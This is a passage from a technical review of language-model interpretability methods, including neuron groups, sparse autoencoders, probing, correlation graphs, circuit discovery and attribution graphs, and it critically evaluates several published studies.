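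In Llama, the activation distributions for different concepts mostly lay close together. The paper's appendix reports that the distributions overlapped by more than half in 76% of comparisons between pairs of emotions and 56% of those between news topics, although its abstract describes the overlap as minimal. This overlap fits the large losses on other concepts in the table. The range method still did better than whole-neuron masking, but part of that advantage must come from changing fewer activation values. A comparison with randomly placed ranges of the same width would show how much of the advantage this explains.

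The intervention took place in the second-to-last layer, where a model classifying news has already computed much of its answer. The ranges may therefore reflect the answers "sports" and "business" more than the model's representation of those topics while reading. In GPT-2's early layers, the concepts' ranges overlapped heavily on the same neurons, and distinct ranges only began to appear around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

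### Groups of neurons that fire together

If a concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, a group may be a better unit than a neuron. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find groups in the MLP block without labelled texts. They run a model on $n$ tokens and save the activations of all $d_a$ MLP neurons as the columns of a matrix $A$. After choosing a number of groups $k$, they look for two matrices that satisfy

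$$A \approx GY, \qquad G \in \mathbb{R}^{d_a \times k}, \quad Y \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times n}, \quad Y \geq 0.$$

Each column of $G$ is a group and lists how much each neuron contributes to it. Each column of $Y$ lists how active each group is at one token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because only $Y$ has to be non-negative. An algorithm updates $G$ and $Y$ in turn to reduce the squared difference between $A$ and $GY$, and keeps only the largest entries in each group. A language model then labels each group from the tokens where it is most active. The matrix $W_2$ maps MLP activations back to the residual stream, so a group $g$ writes to the stream in the direction $W_2 g$.

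Here is an example with three neurons and three tokens, where the first token concerns Monday, the second Saturday, and the third both:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron belongs to both groups, while the other two distinguish the days. But the same activations also have a second exact factorisation:

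$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now one group is active on every token and the other turns Monday into Saturday. The groups in both versions are equally sparse, so we can't tell from the activations alone which groups the model uses. The result also depends on $k$. When Shafran and colleagues factorised their groups again with smaller values of $k$, groups for single days merged into groups for the weekend or the middle of the week, and then into one group for days in general.

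They therefore tested the weekday groups by intervening on GPT-2 Large. With the prompt "I think that", they amplified either the neurons common to all seven days or those exclusive to one day. Amplifying the common neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's exclusive neurons raised "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six names. The separation wasn't perfect, since Saturday's neurons also raised "Sunday" by 0.7, but the pattern is good evidence that the model produces day names using a common set of neurons plus more specific ones. This evidence is only about which words the model produces, and a model could have these neurons without being able to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

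Shafran and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of feature steer Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 100 SNMF groups per layer, 100 features drawn at random from large public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and 100 features from a small SAE trained on the same data as SNMF. For each concept, they computed a difference in means from 72 sentences that expressed it and 72 that didn't. They added each feature at seven strengths, with both signs, and sampled eight continuations of "I think that" for each setting. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the researchers kept the best setting for each feature.

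SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference in means. The GPT-4o-mini scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human scores on 50 examples. The comparison with the public SAEs favors SNMF because a method with only 100 groups tends to find broad concepts, which are easier to work into an arbitrary sentence. The small SAE removes that difference, but researchers rarely use SAEs with so few features. Shafran and colleagues kept $k$ below 500 throughout, so it is unclear whether SNMF would keep its advantage with thousands of groups.

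### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also looks for features in unlabelled activations, but it allows many more of them than there are neurons. This suits the superposition hypothesis. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest design. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

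$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. For each feature, the SAE learns a direction for reading it (a row of $W_e$) and a direction for writing it (a column of $W_d$). Researchers usually fix the length of the columns of $W_d$, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making $z$ small and the columns long.

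The penalty makes the strengths too low. If $h$ is exactly 3 times a feature's unit-length writing direction, the loss is $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

An SAE's dictionary has the same uncertainty as the groups in SNMF. A feature in a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one, and Haider and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. The encoder also computes each feature from a weighted sum of the activations, so it is poor at detecting features that the model stores linearly but that no weighted sum can recover.

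Since an SAE can have a million features, researchers label them automatically. They collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. In fuzzing, one way to score the description, the researcher marks tokens in new excerpts, sometimes those on which the feature is active and sometimes others. A language model given only the description and the marked excerpts judges which excerpts are marked correctly, and researchers often summarise its success as an AUROC.

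### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAE features match the concepts that a model uses, a probe built on them should need fewer examples and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether one sentence entailed another. Most experiments used the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, and public SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features.

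For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features with the largest difference in means and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of probe on the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They chose the best probe by validation performance and measured its test score, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

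With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not raise the average score when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. With wrong training labels, one SAE probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, the SAE probe did worse than logistic regression.

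An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used a single dataset, and its probes took each feature's highest activation across all tokens instead of its activation at the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest activations on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline access to all tokens, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with a weaker baseline.

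An SAE feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature is therefore closer to a detector for an English phrase than to the concept of a living room, although the English score alone would have been good evidence for the concept. Automatic labels can also be wrong even when a feature tracks a concept well. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label described it as the names of researchers and scientific authors.

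The average result counts against the claim that these SAEs isolated the datasets' concepts better than an ordinary probe could. But Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only slightly, since logistic regression can already find a useful direction. They also cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes on all tokens beat single-token baselines on safety-related datasets. As in the Anthropic comparison, the baseline was at a disadvantage because it used less of the text.

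### SAEs on random transformers

A good interpretability score is supposed to show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on transformers that had learned nothing. They took the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced all their weights with random numbers that had the same average and variance as the trained ones. In another version, they kept the trained token embeddings (the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors) and randomised the rest. They also tested the models with their initial weights from before training.

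As a control, they gave the trained models a fresh random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as residual stream dimensions. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested a description of each feature.

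Across model sizes, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random models, and both were much higher than the control's near-chance scores. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very few features reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same.

One reason may be that random weights still turn the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In one random model, for example, a feature in layer 20 was active on the word "Stark", whether it came from "Tony Stark" or "Starkville". The largest model's SAE has about 262,000 features, more than enough for one per token in the vocabulary. A description of a single-word feature can easily pass a test, even though the network has learned nothing about what the word means. Heap and colleagues also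 suggest a more general reason, that text is already made up of many sparse features and random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. Their experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both possibilities.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on vocabulary token $t$, the entropy

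$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that only responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models the average entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. One feature in layer 8, for example, responded to phrases about economic development.

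Heap and colleagues' result limits what the average score can prove. A researcher who reports that most features of an SAE have accurate descriptions hasn't yet shown that the model learned those concepts, because an untrained network would give a similar figure. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, but a feature for a particular concept needs its own evidence, such as activity on many different wordings.

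*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained language model but freezes either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values. Probes on the top five features scored only 3–8% below those from a fully trained SAE. High accuracy from a few SAE features is therefore also weak evidence that SAE training has found the model's own features.

### Known and unknown concepts

Supporters of SAEs reply that these tests apply them to the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods when the researcher already has a concept in mind, as in probing or steering, but argues that they are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. In an audit for bias, for example, a researcher who doesn't know which property of the input is influencing the model's decisions can't label examples of it to train a probe.

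Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues support this reply. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text, a feature that mainly responded to punctuation achieved an AUROC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature repeatedly flagged sentences labelled as grammatical, and many turned out to be mislabelled. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, the results differed from about 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, the single feature did better than logistic regression.

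The researchers later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems. When they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, for example, it too responded most to punctuation. This weakens the claim that only SAEs can reveal such problems, but a flaw is easier to find with a second method once the first has revealed it. An SAE also splits an activation into many features that a researcher can inspect separately, while a probe gives one direction per label.

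In the study of reasoning, the validity of an argument is a known concept with clear labels, so an SAE feature for it has to be compared with an ordinary probe. Researchers often don't know in advance which intermediate results a model computes on the way to an answer, so an SAE could suggest where to look. They would still need to test such a feature on the same intermediate result in different words or another language, which is the kind of test that the living-room feature failed.

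## Graphs of interacting neurons and features

A list of concept neurons or SAE features leaves out how they relate to each other. Suppose two neurons both have the activations 0, 1, 0, 1 on the four tokens of a text. On a second text, the first neuron has the same activations as before, but the second has 1, 0, 1, 0. The texts differ only in whether the neurons are active together, so a probe on average activations could not distinguish them, because each neuron averages ½ on both texts.

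A graph can record relationships between neurons, features or larger components. These are its nodes, and each edge is a number for a pair of them. The number is a correlation in some graphs and an estimated causal effect in others, meaning how much the second node would change if someone changed the first. Neither implies the other. Two neurons that both respond to the word "not" are correlated even if neither affects the other. A neuron can also affect another without being correlated with it, for example when it directly raises the other's activation but also activates a third neuron that lowers that activation by the same amount.

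### Correlation graphs

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, trained probes on correlations instead of activations. They call the method graph probing. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream at one layer, of which GPT-2 has $n = 768$. As the model reads a text of $t$ tokens, neuron $i$ produces a time series $h_{i1}, \dots, h_{it}$. The edge between neurons $i$ and $j$ is the Pearson correlation of their series:

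$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{ik} - \bar{h}_i)(h_{jk} - \bar{h}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik} - \bar{h}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk} - \bar{h}_j)^2}}.$$

The correlation between the two neurons above is 1 on the first text and −1 on the second. Each text has its own $n \times n$ matrix of correlations between all pairs of neurons. The researchers wrote the matrix out as one long list of numbers and trained either a linear probe or a small neural network on that list.

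The main target was the model's perplexity on the same text,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. Zheng and colleagues used about 10,000 web passages per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Other probes predicted the year of an artwork or the location of a place. The table gives the results for GPT-2 as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

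| Target | Linear, activations | Linear, correlations | Network, activations | Network, correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Year of an artwork | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Location of a place | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Results for perplexity were similar in small Pythia and Qwen models, where linear probes scored 0.86 using correlations and about 0.42 using activations. Correlations had a much smaller advantage for places, where a network using GPT-2's activations did as well as a linear probe using the correlations.

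Zheng and colleagues conclude that neural topology contains much richer information about performance than activations do. But the correlations come from those same activations, so they can't contain anything that the full time series lacks. The baseline did not use the full time series, and for years and places it used each neuron's average activation. Zheng and colleagues don't specify how the perplexity baseline combined the tokens, but any single vector of 768 numbers leaves out most of how the activations varied.

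The graph probe, by contrast, received 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, of which 294,528 are distinct because the matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal. Memorisation can't explain its score, because the test passages were held out, but the larger input could. Zheng and colleagues report no baseline with as many inputs or parameters. To match the input sizes, one could give the activation probe the products of all pairs of average activations, or compress the graph probe's correlations to 768 numbers.

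With only the strongest 10% of edges kept, the graph probe did nearly as well as before, and with only the strongest 1% its $R^2$ was still above 0.6. However, 1% of GPT-2's matrix is about 5,900 entries, nearly eight times the size of an activation vector. Which edges are kept can also differ between texts, and the probe can use those differences. For larger graphs, Zheng and colleagues developed a graph neural network probe, which shares weights between edges and so needs far fewer parameters. Probes on sparse graphs reached an $R^2$ of up to 0.91 on models with up to 14 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the probe's parameter count explains the whole gap, but the probe still receives pairwise relations that the baseline does not.

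A baseline computed from the text alone is also missing. Repetition is a possible confound, because repetitive text is easy to predict and makes the activations repeat. Length is another, because a longer passage gives the model more context for its later predictions. If we treat tokens as independent, the chance variation in a correlation is about 0.06 for 256 tokens and 0.03 for 1,024, so the matrix contains information about length. A probe given only the passage's length, share of repeated words and average word frequency would show how much of the 0.85 these properties explain.

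In another test, Zheng and colleagues combined 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with true and false answers and trained probes to tell which answers were true. Correlation probes beat the activation baselines by up to 9.73% in accuracy. The researchers interpret this as a difference between factual and hallucinated responses, but the answers came from the dataset, not the model. They also don't report whether they kept all answers to the same question together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

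### Hub neurons

To find out whether models rely on these graphs, Zheng and colleagues looked for hubs, which are neurons strongly correlated with many others. Nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs in two Qwen2.5 models were hubs on every text. The researchers then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero at all tokens and tested the models on MMLU. In the smallest model, which has 896 neurons per layer, 1% is about nine neurons.

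Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentage points or relative drops. If they are relative, a 45.4% drop would take a model from 47% to about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

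The experiment shows that the models depend on these neurons, and that correlations identify important neurons better than activations do. Zheng and colleagues also call it causal evidence that models use their topology, but setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, not just its relations to other neurons. Researchers compute the correlation matrix after the model has read the whole text, and no component of the model takes it as input. The hubs are also nearly the same on every text, so they are unlikely to explain what distinguishes one text from another.

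The edges can't be direct causal effects, because the nodes all belong to the same layer, and at a given token the coordinates of the residual stream after a layer don't feed into one another. A graph of causal effects has to connect earlier parts of the network to later ones.

### Muting one neuron at a time

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build such a graph by muting neurons. They tested it only on vision models, mostly image classifiers such as ResNet50. For a given image, they set neuron $c$ in one layer to zero and measure how far each neuron $j$ in the next layer falls from its original activation $a_j$ to a new value $\hat{a}_j$. The neuron sensitivity score is

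$$S_{c \to j} = \frac{\max(0,\ a_j - \hat{a}_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ a_k - \hat{a}_k)}.$$

If muting $c$ lowers one neuron by 3, lowers another by 1 and raises a third by 2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The score therefore doesn't measure inhibition. It also doesn't measure the absolute size of an effect, since falls of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same scores.

Kwon and colleagues add a second condition, association, which they measure as the share of the source neuron's most activating images that are also among the target neuron's. An edge must score high on both conditions. The search starts from neurons whose activation on a given image is in the top 1% across the dataset, and follows edges from layer to layer until no more edges meet both conditions. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the search found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

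When the researchers muted all the neurons in an image's circuits, ResNet50's average output score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. It fell to 16.1 when they muted the same number of neurons outside the circuits, and to 15.7 when they muted random neurons. Part of this difference could arise because the search begins with very active neurons, and muting those usually changes the output more than muting quiet ones. Muting equally active neurons outside the circuits would show how much of the difference comes from activity alone.

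The method can also miss connections when neurons back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to activate a third, muting one has little effect, so the graph shows no edge. Detecting such cases requires measuring the joint effect of the two neurons.

### Patching the edges of a transformer

In language models, researchers usually replace a value with one from another run instead of zero. Take "The keys to the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The key to the cabinet" as the corrupted one, and let $m$ be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Because components add to the residual stream, the input of a later component $B$ is a sum over everything before it (again leaving out the rescaling step):

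$$x_B = e + \sum_{A \text{ before } B} o_A,$$

where $e$ is the token embedding and $o_A$ is the output of component $A$. To test the edge from $A$ to $B$, a researcher replaces $o_A$ in this sum with $o'_A$, its value on the corrupted prompt. All other components still receive the original $o_A$. If $m$ falls, the connection from $A$ to $B$ helped the model choose "are".

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it, the algorithm repeatedly removes the edges whose patching has the smallest effect on the output. The remaining edges form the circuit. This is slow because it requires a separate run of the model for each edge. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block, so there are 11,298 pairs in which one component can feed the other.

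Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together by using gradients. For a small change, the effect on $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx (o'_A - o_A) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_B}.$$

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that this takes only two forward passes, which provide $o_A$ and $o'_A$, and one backward pass, which provides the gradients.

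The estimate can fail when the change is large. Suppose $m = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the strength of a plural signal, and $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower $m$ by 1. But $m$ is flat at $x = 3$, so the gradient is zero and EAP estimates no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two runs. The gradient is 1 for $x$ between 0 and 1 and 0 for $x$ between 1 and 3, so the average is $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the estimate is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$, which is correct.

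The circuit may also depend on the exact prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or about 0.43. According to *Demystifying Variance*, rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every phrasing. A circuit found on arguments of the form "All A are B" could therefore be specific to that wording.

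The replacement values also matter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares tests that set the components outside a circuit to zero or to their averages with a stricter test. The stricter test requires the output to stay close to the original for every value those components could take over a range of inputs.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated things, so an edge between two of them is hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic instead built graphs whose nodes are learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

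$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ the list of feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero.

Replacing all MLP blocks with these predictions gives an imperfect replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers kept only those where the original was right with less than 80% confidence.

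To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error node at each layer and token to make up the difference. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The error nodes ensure that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

With those quantities fixed, one feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

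$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from the source's writing directions to the target's reading direction. For example, suppose a feature receives 2 from one source, 1 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.4, and removing the first source should lower it to 1.4 if nothing else changes.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand into supernodes.

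### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could produce this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

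The graph contains both routes. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin". The shortcut reaches "Austin" from Dallas without the Texas step.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the naming group but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the naming group itself, the model completed the sentence with something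 other than a capital.

They then ran a similar prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied only on a memorised link to Austin should not have given this answer. Together with the inhibition results, this is good evidence that the model computes an intermediate result that affects its answer, as in the swap from "spider" to "ant" with the J-lens. It doesn't show how much the Texas step contributes in a normal run compared with the shortcut, because the researchers pushed features to unusual values.

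Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was also guaranteed, because the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically matched the direct effects in the graph. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the researchers also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence, and the Sacramento answer is such a change.

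*ADAG* (2026) later traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a different method. Steering a cluster labelled as the first token of capital cities made the model answer with the intermediate result, "Texas", instead of "Austin", with a probability of 93.4%. Steering the cluster for Dallas and Texas still left "Austin" at 52.7%, perhaps because other clusters also carried the information.

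*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extended the test to 100 questions of this type, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the features were present but the pipeline missed them. The Dallas graph is therefore typical in having such a supernode, although finding one doesn't by itself prove that the answer depended on it.

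A model's intermediate results in arithmetic can be quite unlike the steps a person would write down. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. The last-digit path contains features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

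Some such intermediate step is necessary because a feature that received input separately from each number could not be active exactly when the sum is 5. Its total input would be the sum of the two numbers' separate contributions, so its inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would add up to the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs were both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the last two would be as well, and the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

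### Completeness and faithfulness

Influence from an error node has no explanation, so the share of influence that comes from error nodes indicates how incomplete a graph is. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

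$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score counts only the influence that can be traced back to the tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, so a path that starts at an error node but passes through a feature still counts in part. Weighting each node by its influence on the output (1 for the output itself and 0.8 for the feature), the average of 0.8 and 0.7 is about 0.76.

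In one example from the 18-layer model, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. With that design, about 38% of the influence on the output still starts in error nodes.

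A high completeness score can also be misleading. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model's weights and kept using the transcoder from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness by only about 0.06. The researchers attribute the gap to error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer model.

Both scores describe the replacement model after the error nodes have corrected it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own, so researchers should also compare its outputs with the original model's. The results of these comparisons depend on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used its own prompts, so the figure isn't comparable with the 50%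 that Ameisen and colleagues found on harder ones.

Small circuits are easier to read but can leave out most of the model's behaviour on a task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a study of feature circuits in which the circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A faithfulness of 1 would mean that the circuit alone reproduced the model's full behaviour on the task.

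A graph can also reproduce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features and comparing the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compared the effects of perturbations in the corrected replacement model and the original model. These effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph's predictions are therefore less reliable for long chains than for neighbouring steps.

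The length of a path in a graph depends on the transcoder as well as the model, which matters when counting the steps in a model's reasoning. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in the first layer. This removes repetition but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

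Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Often the crucial step is in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed and so doesn't explain. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct.

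Arguments are likely to raise the same problem. To work out whether Ann is older than Cal, a model must combine the two premises that mention Ben. If it does this by attending from one premise to the other, an attribution graph could show what information moved between them but not why the model selected it.

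## Higher-order structures built from joint effects

Suppose a target neuron computes $\max(a, b)$, and its inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the target at 1, because the other still supplies the maximum. Setting both to zero lowers the target to 0. A graph built by zeroing one neuron at a time would therefore give this target no incoming edges, although it depends entirely on $a$ and $b$.

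If $\Delta_a$, $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_{ab}$ are the drops in the target after removing $a$, $b$ and both, the interaction between them is $\Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b$. With both inputs at 1, three simple targets give:

| Target | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

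Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these patterns OR, ADDER and AND gates. They distinguish the gates by also running the test in reverse, starting with both inputs removed and restoring one. Restoring $a$ raises the maximum from 0 to 1 but leaves the minimum at 0, so edges that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and edges that matter only when removed belong to AND gates. In GPT-2 small, almost all the edges of an OR gate came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are backups for each other.

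*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured such backups directly in the same model, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Removing the three attention heads that normally supply the name lowered the model's preference for the right answer by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with their backups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum.

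Interactions can also help show whether a model reasons. A model that reasons its way to "Ann is older than Cal" needs both "Ann is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Cal", so removing either premise should reduce its support for the conclusion as much as removing both. A model that adds up how well the conclusion fits each premise should lose a little support with each removal. This difference isn't decisive, because a model that adds up support and then applies a threshold can also need both premises.

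### Hypergraphs and simplicial complexes

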